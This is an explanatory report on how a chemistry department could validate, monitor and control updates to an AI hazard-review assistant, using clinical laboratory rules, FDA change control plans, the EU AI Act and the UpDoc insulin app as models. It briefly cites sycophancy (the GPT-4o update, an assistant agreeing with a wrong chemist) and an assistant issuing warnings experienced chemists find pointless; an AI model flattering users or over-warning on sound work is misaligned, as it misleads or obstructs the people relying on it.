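Analytical sensitivity has a less obvious counterpart for an AI assistant. Newitt (2024), in *Molecular Oncology*, describes how laboratories can mix tumor DNA with normal DNA in different proportions to find the smallest share of tumor cells at which a machine-learning cancer test still works. A department could similarly take a complete plan for a hydride reaction and remove the quantities, the solvent volume and the workup one by one until the assistant stopped raising a hazard it had raised before. That would give the department a minimum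 level of detail to require from chemists.

The idea of interference also applies well to AI assistants. Red cells that burst in a blood sample release potassium and make the potassium result too high. In a plan, the interfering material might be a page of standard text about gloves, or a paragraph left over from another experiment. A tester can add such text to a plan and see whether any important warnings disappear.

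A reference interval describes what is normal in the people a laboratory serves, and an AI product can fail by misjudging what is normal. *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025) reports that physicians at Emory University have largely ignored a model that alerts them to bleeding in the brain. Many of the hospital's inpatients had just had surgery, so their physicians expected to see blood there. A research group that uses hydrides every day could similarly tire of an assistant that explains water-reactivity in every list. The department should therefore run sound plans from each group through the assistant and count the warnings that experienced chemists consider pointless.

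The analogy does not hold for the reportable range. Glucose values lie on a numerical scale, so if the analyzer is accurate at 50, 140 and 220, it's reasonable to trust it at 180. Free-text requests can't be ordered this way, so an assistant that handles a hydride in one plan and a strong oxidizer in another may still miss the danger of putting them together. The department can only list the materials, operations and scales it has tested, including some combinations, and treat everything else as outside the range.

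### No maker's claim to verify

The lighter route, which suits the glucose test, requires a performance claim from the maker that the laboratory can check, such as "finds 95% of critical omissions in plans for work with water-reactive solids at up to 50 grams". No maker appears to publish a claim like this for hazard advice, and a benchmark score isn't a substitute. CLIA requires the heavier route for tests that come without the maker's performance figures, so by analogy a purchased assistant belongs there too.

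Even if a maker did publish such a claim, the department might void it by changing the product. Even a harmless-looking instruction, such as keeping lists to ten items, could push the warning about leftover reagent off the end. Under a strict reading, every local prompt would count as a modification, which would leave almost no assistant unmodified. A workable compromise would be to count a setting as normal use if the maker tested and documented it, and to count anything the department writes itself as a modification.

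If a maker published its performance claim and test conditions, and an independent body had checked the claim, each department could verify it on a few dozen of its own plans. At present every department has to do the full validation itself, which few are equipped for, so buyers still have good reason to ask makers for a claim.

### Two reasons to check again

Calibration verification checks that a test still reads correctly across its range. For tests that need calibration, section 493.1255 requires this check at least once every six months, using a low, a middle and a high value. *Calibration and Calibration Verification*, a brochure from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the CLIA program, describes calibration material as a solution with a known amount of the substance being measured.

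Events that also trigger the check include a complete change of reagents, major maintenance, the replacement of a critical part, and an unusual shift in the control results that the laboratory can't otherwise correct. A laboratory may skip the check after a change of reagents if it can show that new lots don't affect its results.

A new model version is most like the replacement of a critical part, so it should trigger a new check. The six-month rule covers changes nobody noticed. These matter more for an assistant because its provider can alter filters or routing without telling the department. Six months is a long time between checks for such a product, so it makes more sense as a maximum.

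Section 493.1281 also requires a laboratory that runs the same test on different instruments or at different sites to evaluate twice a year how the results relate. The results may differ, but the laboratory has to know how. A university where chemistry uses one assistant and engineering uses another could give both the same 20 plans every six months and compare their responses.

Between these checks, laboratories run controls (samples with known results) on each day they test patients. For a yes-or-no test, they need a positive and a negative control. The department's daily check of the assistant should likewise include sound plans as well as plans with known hazards, because an assistant that warned about everything would pass a check that used only hazardous plans. Under section 493.1256 of the eCFR, staff must also handle controls the same way as patient samples. For the assistant, that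 means uploading test plans through the page that chemists use, since a separate test interface might have different instructions or filters. Where no control material exists, the laboratory must find another way to detect errors, so the department would still need a check even if there were no certified "standard plan".

### Rechecking the cases that looked fine

The CLIA rule closest to plan review concerns cervical smears, which a person or a machine screens for abnormal cells. A missed abnormality is an omission, and normally nobody would look again at a slide called negative. Section 493.1274 therefore requires qualified staff to review at least 10% of the slides called negative before the laboratory reports those results. The selection must be random and include patients at higher than average risk.

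A department that reviews 200 plans a year might find no serious omission in 150 of them. Rechecking 10% of those would mean rechecking 15 plans. If one in 20 of the 150 actually had a serious omission, a sample of 15 would have about a 54% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁵). A sample of 50 would have about a 92% chance. A small department probably needs to recheck more than 10%, starting with its most dangerous work.

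The same section limits each person to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, and cautions that this limit is not to be treated as a target. Chemistry departments rarely set such a limit for safety officers, although tired reviewers probably miss more there too.

### Proficiency testing

A laboratory's own checks can't easily reveal a mistake it makes consistently. In proficiency testing, an outside program sends the same samples to many laboratories, which report their results without knowing the correct values. For most tests under CLIA, a program sends five samples three times a year, and a laboratory has to get at least four of the five right. The laboratory must treat the samples like patient samples and may not discuss its results with other laboratories before the deadline. More than 36,000 CLIA laboratories were enrolled when CMS and CDC proposed updating the rules,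 according to AHA's *CMS and CDC Rule would update proficiency testing requirements for CLIA laboratories*.

A single round is a weak test. A laboratory that gets only 70% of such samples right would pass about 53% of the time, but would have a 15% chance of passing three rounds in a row. The staff also know which samples came from the program, though not the answers, and may take more care with them.

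No such program appears to exist for laboratory hazard advice. Twenty universities could set one up without much money. An organizer would write five plans with deliberate omissions, and each department would have its own assistant and usual signatories review them. If only one department failed to notice a missing disposal step, its instructions or reviewers would be the likely cause, but if every department using the same foundation model failed to notice it, the likely cause would be the model. The organizer would need experts to set the correct answers, because twenty assistants built on two or three models might agree on the same mistake.

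### The parallel rules in ISO 15189

The current edition of ISO 15189, the international accreditation standard for medical laboratories, dates from 2022 and makes the same division as CLIA. Clause 7.3.2 requires a laboratory to verify that it can achieve the performance specified by the manufacturer or the method. Clause 7.3.3 requires validation in much the same cases as ISO/IEC 17025, such as when the laboratory has designed or modified a method itself. If the issuing body revises a method, the laboratory repeats the verification as far as necessary.

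ISO 15189 requires laboratories to identify risks of harm to patients, whereas ISO/IEC 17025 ties a laboratory's response to the effect on the validity of its results. The ISO 15189 requirement is closer to what a chemistry department needs, though the department would assess harm to chemists instead. For information systems, the supplier validates the system and the laboratory verifies that it functions before introducing it. Later changes, including those to configuration, fall under the same rule as in ISO/IEC 17025, so rewriting the assistant's instructions would require new evidence.

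ISO 15189 doesn't impose CLIA's fixed six-month interval. Where no suitable proficiency testing program exists, it also allows alternatives such as exchanging samples with another laboratory. Two chemistry departments could similarly start by exchanging ten old plans each.

### What the College of American Pathologists has said about machine learning

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) accredits medical laboratories and inspects them under CLIA. It has published more on AI than CLIA or ISO 15189 contains, though most of it is advice. Hanna, Olson and colleagues (2024) noted in a CAP concept paper, *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology*, that pathology laboratories had no formal guidelines for verifying or validating machine learning systems.

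The paper's 15 recommendations keep CLIA's distinction between verification and validation. According to the summary in CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts* (2024), laboratories should verify an authorized model that they haven't modified and validate one that they have modified or built. They should also calculate sample sizes, test precision, manage changes, train staff, and keep monitoring the model after introducing it.

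By December 2025, the advice had become stricter. Albert writes in CAP's magazine that laboratories need a full validation even for a tool with FDA approval. This is hard to reconcile with the concept paper, but full validation seems safer for now, since scanners, stains and patients differ between hospitals. Nicholas Spies, a member of CAP's AI committee, adds that the usual validation of a laboratory test may not be enough for AI, particularly for unusual cases and changes in the patient population.

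In one local validation, the University of Texas Medical Branch tested a prostate cancer product on 318 slides from its own archive, 104 of them malignant. The selection included small tumors, rare forms and benign tissue that resembles cancer, and a pathologist reviewed every slide to confirm the original diagnosis. The product rated 91% of the malignant slides as high probability and the rest as medium, so the hospital reported a sensitivity (the share of real cancers found) of 100%. It also rated two benign slides as high probability, for a specificity (the share of benign slides correctly left alone) of 99%.

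Those two percentages use different cut-offs. A medium rating counts as a detection in the 100% figure but not as a false alarm in the 99% figure. If only a high rating counts, sensitivity is 91%. A department could make the same mistake by including every minor remark when counting the hazards the assistant found, but only urgent warnings when counting false alarms. Also, with zero misses in 104 cancers, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.8%, at 95% confidence.

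The hospital describes the product as a second look, and its pathologists still review every slide, but they also use it to decide which cases to open first in the morning. A department should watch for a similar shift in use, in which a tool meant to add hazards to a plan is used to choose which plans to read carefully. The hospital doesn't give residents their own access because it wants them to learn to recognize cancer without the product. New chemists could write their own hazard lists for similar reasons.

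In a teaching case from the College of American Pathologists' *How to validate AI algorithms in anatomic pathology*, the medical director sets pass marks in advance of 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity. The system achieves 96% sensitivity and 91% specificity for carcinoma, and 95% and 87% for dysplasia, an earlier abnormality. The text describes these results as exceeding the criteria, although the sensitivity for dysplasia only equals the pass mark. An acceptance criterion should be written as "at least" or "more than" so that nobody has to decide whether an equal score passes after seeing the result.

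Another CAP group, Furtado, Ikemura and colleagues, compared existing accreditation requirements with the needs of machine learning in *General Applicability of Existing College of American Pathologists Accreditation Requirements* (2024), and concluded that the requirements could serve as general guidelines for cancer tests that use it. In Newitt's account, Furtado stresses that the model is one component of a test, so the laboratory should validate the whole process from the specimen onward where appropriate, and revalidate after modifications. This supports testing the assistant together with the chemists and safety officers who use it.

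CAP's accreditation checklists have changed less. The College of American Pathologists' *CAP Accreditation Checklists* (2025) lists 21 checklists, none of them devoted to AI. The 2025 edition came out on December 9, 2025, and still appears to be the latest. According to the College's *Essential checklist updates for laboratory accreditation* (2025), the edition includes a disclaimer that forbids people to use AI to manipulate the checklists, which are CAP's intellectual property, but the disclaimer does not address validation. A new requirement on risk management is more relevant. Newitt (2026), in *2025 checklist*, reports that CAP wants laboratories to begin assessing risks when they introduce a new method, instrument or workflow, before anything has gone wrong.

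CLIA may change too. On July 16, 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for comments on modernizing it, though the request itself changes no requirements (Bond, Schoeneck & King, *The future of lab compliance*, 2026). ADLM (2026), the US association for laboratory medicine, recommended holding AI tools to the same validation and monitoring standards as traditional tests. The agencies also asked whether companies that analyze patient data without handling the specimen should need their own CLIA certificates (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026). A foundation model provider is in a similar position when it analyzes a chemist's plan remotely, but no certificate covers that work.

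## The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A hospital can adopt a glucose test after a modest check because of the manufacturer's evidence, but that evidence covers only one version of the product. The FDA therefore has separate rules for what the manufacturer may change later. These rules deal more directly than the laboratory rules with a product whose AI model keeps changing.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that most of the AI devices the FDA authorized in 2024 went through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, such as a significant change in design or material, and for a major change in the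 intended use. Minor changes likely need no FDA review, but the manufacturer still has to document them. The rule is stricter for devices that need premarket approval, a more demanding route. Any change that affects their safety or effectiveness needs a supplement to the approval, with some exceptions.

The 510(k) rule depends on what a change *could* do, so good test results don't exempt a manufacturer from it. A company that retrains its AI model every few months might therefore need a new submission each time, and hospitals would keep using the older version while the FDA reviewed the better one.

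### Permission before the change exists

Congress created a way around this in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan (a "change plan") with its device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without another submission. The FDA may require the plan to include instructions for users, performance requirements, and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended.

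Section 515C applies to every kind of device. The FDA issued separate guidance for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. The new edition seems to have kept the substance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan, decision flowchart and six example devices as the 2024 text. An amendment that took effect on February 2, 2026 changed the quality rules behind the guidance, basing them on ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. The FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones.

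Change plans are optional and the guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow a plan once the FDA has authorized it. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission.

### What goes into a plan

A change plan has three parts. The *description of modifications* lists what the manufacturer intends to change and how well the changed device must perform. For each change, the manufacturer should state whether software or a person will implement it, whether every customer will get the same version, and how often to expect updates. The FDA recommends keeping the list short.

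The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the acceptance criteria. The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each individual change, how one change might affect another, and the combined effect of all the changes. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows why the combined effect needs its own assessment, because each change in that update had looked beneficial separately.

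The protocol needs the most work. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. The protocol for this change has four components.

*Data management* covers where the new recordings will come from and who decides whether a patient was really unstable. The manufacturer also has to sequester the test data, so that the people developing the model can't access it. The test recordings should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. Otherwise the model might do well only because it has learned the practices of one intensive care unit.

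*Re-training* covers which parts of the model may change and what will trigger re-training, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the signals. It also covers how the manufacturer will limit overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data that don't hold elsewhere.

*Performance evaluation* covers the study design, the measurements, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria. The manufacturer tests the entire device, including functions it didn't mean to change, and compares the new version with both the original and the previous one. If the new version fails a criterion and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out.

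*Update procedures* cover how the new version will reach hospitals, what users will be told about it, how the manufacturer will monitor it afterwards, and whether there are criteria for going back to the old version.

The one exception to the rule about failures is that the manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a loose cable. This is reasonable, but a company that wants to ship an update will be tempted to blame failures on unrelated causes. A department with the same rule for its assistant should have someone other than the tester decide whether a failed run counts.

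### Working through the alarm example

The FDA's example has letters where a real plan would have numbers. Suppose the original software detects 90% of emergencies, and the plan allows the new version to detect at most 3 percentage points fewer, an allowance called a non-inferiority margin. For the new version to pass, tests have to show that a loss of more than 3 points is unlikely and that it gives significantly fewer false alarms.

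The manufacturer runs both versions on the same 1,000 recorded emergencies. The original detects 900 and the new version 895. The new version misses 25 that the original detected, but detects 20 that the original missed, so the two disagree on 45 recordings. The difference in percentage points, with its 95% interval, is

−0.5 ± 1.96 × √45 / 10 ≈ −0.5 ± 1.3.

The true change therefore probably lies between a loss of 1.8 points and a gain of 0.8. Even a loss of 1.8 points is within the margin, so the new version passes this criterion. If it also gives significantly fewer false alarms, the manufacturer can update the instructions, tell its users, document the change and release it without asking the FDA again.

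Suppose the test had used only 100 recordings, and the new version had missed three emergencies that the original detected and detected two that the original missed. The estimated loss would be just 1 point, but the interval would run from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 3.4. The new version would fail, although it may well be fine, because the test was too small to show it. A chemistry department will often have this problem, since it may have only a few dozen old work plans with known hazards. It can collect more cases or accept a wider margin, but it has to choose the margin before it sees the result.

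In the FDA's other version of the example, the retrained model turns out to have a new ability to predict that a patient will become unstable, which the manufacturer would like to advertise. The plan doesn't cover this ability because nobody had specified how to test predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission. New versions of language models often have abilities that the maker of an assistant didn't ask for, and these would need their own approval too.

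### Why the new version faces two comparisons

Comparing each version only with the one before it would allow a slow decline. Ignoring sampling error, if each update detected 2 percentage points fewer emergencies than the last, every update would pass because the drop is within the 3-point margin. After five updates, the software would detect 80% of emergencies instead of 90%. Comparison with the original would stop the second update, which would be 4 points worse.

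Comparing a new version only with the original has the opposite weakness. If earlier updates had raised detection to 96%, a version at 91% would still pass. But hospital staff who had come to rely on software that misses 4% of emergencies would now have software that misses 9%.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update to Fibresolve, AI software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The original FDA authorization included the software's change plan. The update used both kinds of check. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original device, and its results in patient subgroups could not be worse than the previous version's by more than a set margin. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

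Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a manufacturer tests ten retrained versions, each exactly 3 points worse than the original, on fresh data each time. Each version has about a 2.5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰). Reusing the same test data lets developers gradually learn what is in it. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

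*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops the statistics for a related case, an AI system that judges one study after another while its procedure keeps changing. The system can accept a finding, decline to accept it, or pass the study to a human expert. The third option would also be useful for testing updates. A result like the one with 100 recordings is a reason to find more cases, not proof that the new version is worse.

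### Which changes qualify

A change belongs in a plan if it is specific, the manufacturer can test it, it should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness, and it keeps the device within its intended use. The FDA names three suitable types: improvements in measured performance, new sources or limited new types of input, and certain changes in use, such as better performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves.

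The FDA's other examples, all hypothetical, show how it draws the line.

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyzes skin lesions | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated minimum | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with one condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
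| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| Imaging system that highlights possible cancers | Faster detection without an unacceptable loss of accuracy | Use in a new patient population |

The ventilator example is the strictest of these. The manufacturer made the change it had promised, but the change fell outside the plan because the manufacturer couldn't use the promised method to establish the right answers. A chemistry department would benefit from being equally strict. If its protocol requires two experienced chemists to agree on the hazards in every test plan, and one of them is away, the department shouldn't quietly let the assistant's maker supply the answers.

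The feeding-tube example shows that accuracy doesn't justify a change of purpose. The software detected collapsed lungs as accurately as it detected misplaced tubes, but the FDA had authorized it only for tubes. The same would hold for an assistant that moved from listing hazards to choosing which plans people read.

Few manufacturers have used this route so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found change plans documented for only a minority of the devices from 2024. The guidance came out that December, so later figures may be higher, but there is still little experience of how well the plans work after several updates.

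### When somebody else retrains the model

The FDA designed the guidance around companies that collect their own data, retrain their own models and decide when to release the retrained versions. The maker of a laboratory assistant usually controls the instructions, reference documents and filters, but not the foundation model.

A change plan would work well for the parts that the maker controls. For example, the maker could commit to adding new safety data sheets every three months, testing the assistant on a fixed set of work plans before and after each addition, and withholding the new sheets if the assistant misses a critical hazard that it caught before.

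The maker can't answer many of the FDA's questions about the foundation model. It doesn't know what data the provider trained on, what triggered the retraining or which parts of the model changed. If its test cases draw on published accidents, it also can't rule out that the model was trained on them. At the FDA's January 2025 webinar, an official confirmed that the guidance applies to generative AI but has no specific recommendations for it. The official advised manufacturers to discuss plans involving generative AI with the agency before submitting them.

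Using another language model to grade the answers adds a further difficulty. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for AI judges, though it does include the question of whether errors in the reference standard might be correlated with the device's own errors. They might well be with an AI judge. For example, if the assistant and the judge both overlook the disposal of leftover lithium aluminium hydride, the answer will be marked as a success.

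### Could a plan cover a new foundation model?

There is a good argument that a predetermined change control plan could cover updates to a model trained by someone other than the manufacturer. The FDA counts a change as consistent with the plan if the plan describes it and the manufacturer follows the protocol. This doesn't require the manufacturer to do the training itself. The guidance also allows changes to a model's architecture, such as the number of layers in a neural network, if the manufacturer justifies them, and it accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes.

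Other devices also provide a precedent. FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a presentation on draft guidance for all devices, lists a new supplier of a raw material or hardware component as a suitable change for devices with premarket approval, if the technical specifications are similar. A foundation model is also a bought component. Like a company that buys its model, a company that retrains its own neural network often can't explain exactly why the new version behaves differently, so it also has to rely on testing the finished device. If that testing is good enough for a retrained network, there is no obvious reason it shouldn't be good enough for a model from an outside provider.

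On this view, an assistant's maker could write a specific, testable plan such as: "We will replace model version A with version B from the same provider. The inputs, output format and intended use will stay the same. We will make the change only if the whole assistant passes these 600 cases and performs at least as well as both the original and the current version."

The comparison with suppliers is the weakest step. A manufacturer that switches plastic suppliers can measure the new plastic's strength and purity, which largely determine how the part will behave. Nobody has a comparable specification for a foundation model. The same FDA presentation lists changes that generally don't belong in a plan, including significant changes to components or software and changes that may need new clinical data. A new foundation model could easily be both, since chemists may respond differently to lists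 that are longer or sound more confident, and only a new trial with people would reveal that.

An exchange at the webinar suggests that the FDA would be cautious. When a participant asked whether a plan could cover replacing a conventional algorithm with an AI one, one official said it would depend on the device. Another called the idea "a little bit problematic" because the AI version might need very different studies from the original. Replacing one language model with another is a smaller change, but the same concern applies if the old tests were designed around the old model's weaknesses.

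A language model can also fail in more ways. The alarm software either sounds an alarm or stays silent, so its detection rate and false alarm rate describe most of what can go wrong. An assistant can leave out a hazard, invent one, give too little emphasis to the important one, or agree with a chemist who is wrong. The manufacturer has to show that the specifications it didn't intend to change still hold, but this protects users only against failures that somebody thought to specify.

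The most practical objection is that the FDA's rule is safe because the manufacturer can keep the old version in use if the new one fails, but an assistant's maker can do so only until the provider retires the old model. Anthropic's stated minimum notice is 60 days. With that notice, a six-week validation leaves 18 days to find and test an alternative if the successor fails. The maker will then be under great pressure to decide that the failure wasn't so serious.

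The argument therefore seems to hold for a narrow plan but not a broad one. A regulator could assess a plan to replace version A with version B, which the manufacturer can already test, but not a plan to adopt whatever the provider releases next, because neither the manufacturer nor the FDA knows what the FDA would be authorizing. Even the narrow plan needs an extra rule in case no new model passes before the old one becomes unavailable. For the plan-review assistant, the rule could be to switch it off and go back to human review. The FDA considered updates to generative devices in a 2026 discussion paper but has not settled the matter.

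### A change plan for a chemistry department

A department can use the same structure for changes to its assistant, though it doesn't need the FDA's permission to make them. Its safety committee would take the regulator's place and approve a list of expected changes with a protocol for each. This approval would be narrower than the flexible scope in laboratory accreditation, which relies on a laboratory's general competence to make changes within agreed bounds.

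Sequestration still applies although the department doesn't train the model, because adjusting the assistant's instructions to improve its test results is a kind of training. If someone rewords the instructions until the assistant catches the missing disposal step in a particular test plan, that plan is no longer good evidence. With 100 old work plans, the department might use 40 to improve the instructions and have a colleague lock away the other 60 until the final test. Plans from a different research group would be best to lock away, for the same reason that the FDA prefers test data from other hospitals.

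Comparing a new version with the original also takes preparation, because the original may no longer exist. The department should save the original assistant's full answers to all 60 locked plans, as well as the scores. A safety officer could then compare the old and new lists for the hydride reaction years later, even if the provider has retired the first model.

Finally, chemists need to know when the assistant has changed. The FDA recommends that users get a summary of each change and of the device's current performance. For the assistant, a short notice above the list of hazards would do: "New model since March 3. It finds more storage hazards than the old one but is more likely to miss problems with scale-up." A chemist who is scaling up a reaction would then know to check more carefully for scale-up hazards the assistant missed.

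### The European Union's rule on modifications

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that the United States leaves the regulation of AI systems that keep learning to sector agencies, whereas the EU covers their high-risk uses in the AI Act. The Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets its requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

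The Act also has an explicit exemption that resembles the FDA's change plan. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. Replacing an assistant's foundation model doesn't fit this wording well, because the change doesn't come from the assistant's own learning. The maker would have a better argument under the general definition if it could show that it planned the replacement in the first assessment, but it would then face the same question of how specific the plan was.

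An organization that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can take on the provider's legal duties. An assistant that only comments on chemists' work plans is probably not high-risk under the Act, but one that acts as a safety component of laboratory machinery might be.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applied most of its high-risk rules from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, so the original dates are no longer safe to plan around.

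## The FDA and generative AI: the UpDoc clearance and the 2026 discussion paper

The FDA had manufacturers that train their own models in mind when it wrote its guidance on change plans. Two later events show how it might treat products built on a language model. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, an insulin app whose maker says patients talk to a language model. In August 2026 it asked the public how it should regulate generative AI in medical devices. The FDA has no authority over a chemistry department, but the department could copy much of UpDoc's design and has to answer several of the FDA's questions itself.

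### A conversation around a dose calculator

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan that their physician has set. The FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025, about 12 weeks after receiving the submission. The company announced the clearance on June 25, 2026, and called UpDoc the first medical software to use patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

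The physician uses a web portal to enter the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient types or speaks into a phone app to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken. A connected meter can also send readings. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists two parts in the cloud software behind the app, a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. The software computes each dose from the physician's settings.

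The decision summary doesn't mention a language model. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get through FDA review, infers the design from that summary and a patent. Most likely, the language model holds the conversation and turns it into structured data, such as a reading and a time, and ordinary software then applies the physician's rules to the data.

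Suppose a physician prescribes 20 units a night, with an increase of 2 units if three morning readings average more than 130. The patient's readings are 125, 128 and 115, which average about 123, so the dose should stay the same. If the language model records "one-fifteen" as "one-fifty", the average becomes 134 and the dose goes up, even though the calculator made no error.

Whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device is disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* states that the FDA doesn't appear to have authorized any. MedTech Dive also reported, after the August discussion paper, that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. These statements could be compatible with UpDoc's announcement if they count only devices in which generative AI performs the regulated function, which for UpDoc is working out insulin doses. In any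 case, UpDoc is a weak precedent for an assistant whose language model writes the advice.

### What the FDA accepted as evidence

No clinical study supported the clearance. UpDoc's maker compared the device with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that patients use through a keypad, and submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests. A wrong dose could hurt someone, so the software documentation met the requirements for a "major level of concern". The usability tests included physicians, as well as patients with varying experience with technology and diabetes. The FDA concluded that both groups could use the device without errors that would compromise safety.

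The comparison with d-Nav is informative about UpDoc's dose calculator, which works in a similar way, but much less informative about its conversation, since d-Nav has no such feature. The decision summary gives neither the number of people in the usability tests nor the share of spoken readings that UpDoc recorded correctly. A hospital that wanted to verify UpDoc's performance, as a laboratory does with a new glucose analyzer, would have no published figure to compare with its own.

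Several safeguards limit the harm a misunderstanding can cause. According to the company's summary, published with the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), the system by default limits any single change to 20% of the dose. If a patient reports a symptom that the physician's plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Repeated dose reductions trigger a review by the physician.

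The 20% limit protects better against a single error than a repeated one. Three increases of 20% would take a dose of 20 units to about 35, and a physician can allow increases as often as every three days. The maximum dose would eventually stop the rise. The lock also can't respond to a symptom that the language model failed to record. If a patient says "I've been a bit wobbly since lunch" and the model doesn't record this as a symptom, the software will calculate the next dose as though the patient felt fine.

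### Copying the design for hazardous work

UpDoc's design lets testers validate the dose rules and the conversation separately. The dose rules always give the same output for the same input, so testers can run each case once and concentrate on values around each threshold. They need to test the conversation with many phrasings and accents, and with repeated runs, but they only have to check whether it produced the right data, not whether open-ended medical advice was good.

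A chemistry department could divide its assistant the same way. The language model would read a work plan and extract the reagents, quantities and operations. A table written by the safety officer would supply the mandatory warnings. For lithium aluminium hydride, these would cover moisture, the right extinguisher and disposal of leftovers. With 40 materials, three quantity ranges and five operations, the table would have 600 combinations. Approving 600 expected answers would be tedious but finite, and a computer could then retest every combination against them after each change.

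The model could still miss a reagent because the chemist abbreviated its name, so the app could show the extracted list for the chemist to confirm before applying the rules. Checking three reagents and their quantities is far easier than noticing a hazard missing from a list. The department could also copy UpDoc's lock by sending any plan with an unlisted material straight to the safety officer.

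However, a table covers only the dangers someone thought to put in it, and finding others is a large part of a language model's appeal. The department could let the model add suggestions in a separate section. The rules would then protect against known hazards even if the suggestions were poor, but the suggestions would still need the broader validation because chemists might act on them.

### A change plan without a new language model

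The FDA also cleared a change plan for UpDoc. The decision summary mentions six categories of change but lists five, and the company's summary also lists five: default settings and clinical definitions, insulin products, dosing features, the user interface, and ways of entering data. Every automated test must pass, data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic.

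None of the five categories covers replacing the model behind the conversation. If UpDoc's model comes from an outside provider, the company will probably have to replace it eventually. The plan doesn't permit that change in advance, but the FDA wouldn't necessarily have to review it, because the company assesses whether a change outside the five categories needs a new submission. It might conclude that a new conversation model can't significantly affect safety because the dose rules stay the same. That conclusion would be risky without testing how often the new model misrecords readings and symptoms.

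The plan groups adding Spanish or Mandarin with changes to colors and icons, as improvements to the user interface. But in an app that takes spoken readings, a new language can also change the input, because the model may confuse different numbers in Mandarin than in English. The plan includes usability tests in proportion to risk, which may catch this. A department that lets chemists upload plans in a second language should rerun its test cases in that language.

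### Two axes of risk

Regulators have usually tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA's view that generative AI may have too many of both for this to be practical. UpDoc avoids this problem, but the FDA now has to face it with other products.

The FDA set out possible answers on August 18, 2026, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions. The FDA says on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses. Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law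 firm Covington. The main guidance took years to arrive after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices.

The FDA proposes to judge a function's risk by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing somebody to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The most detailed public account, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), gives the agency's examples. Among functions that only give advice, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, whereas advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to the emergency department is high-risk. When a function acts without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

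Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't lower its place on the grid. The FDA also wants to assess how a whole conversation might develop, since a chat that starts with general information can end in instructions. And a product may rank higher if its users can't judge the output, as patients often can't.

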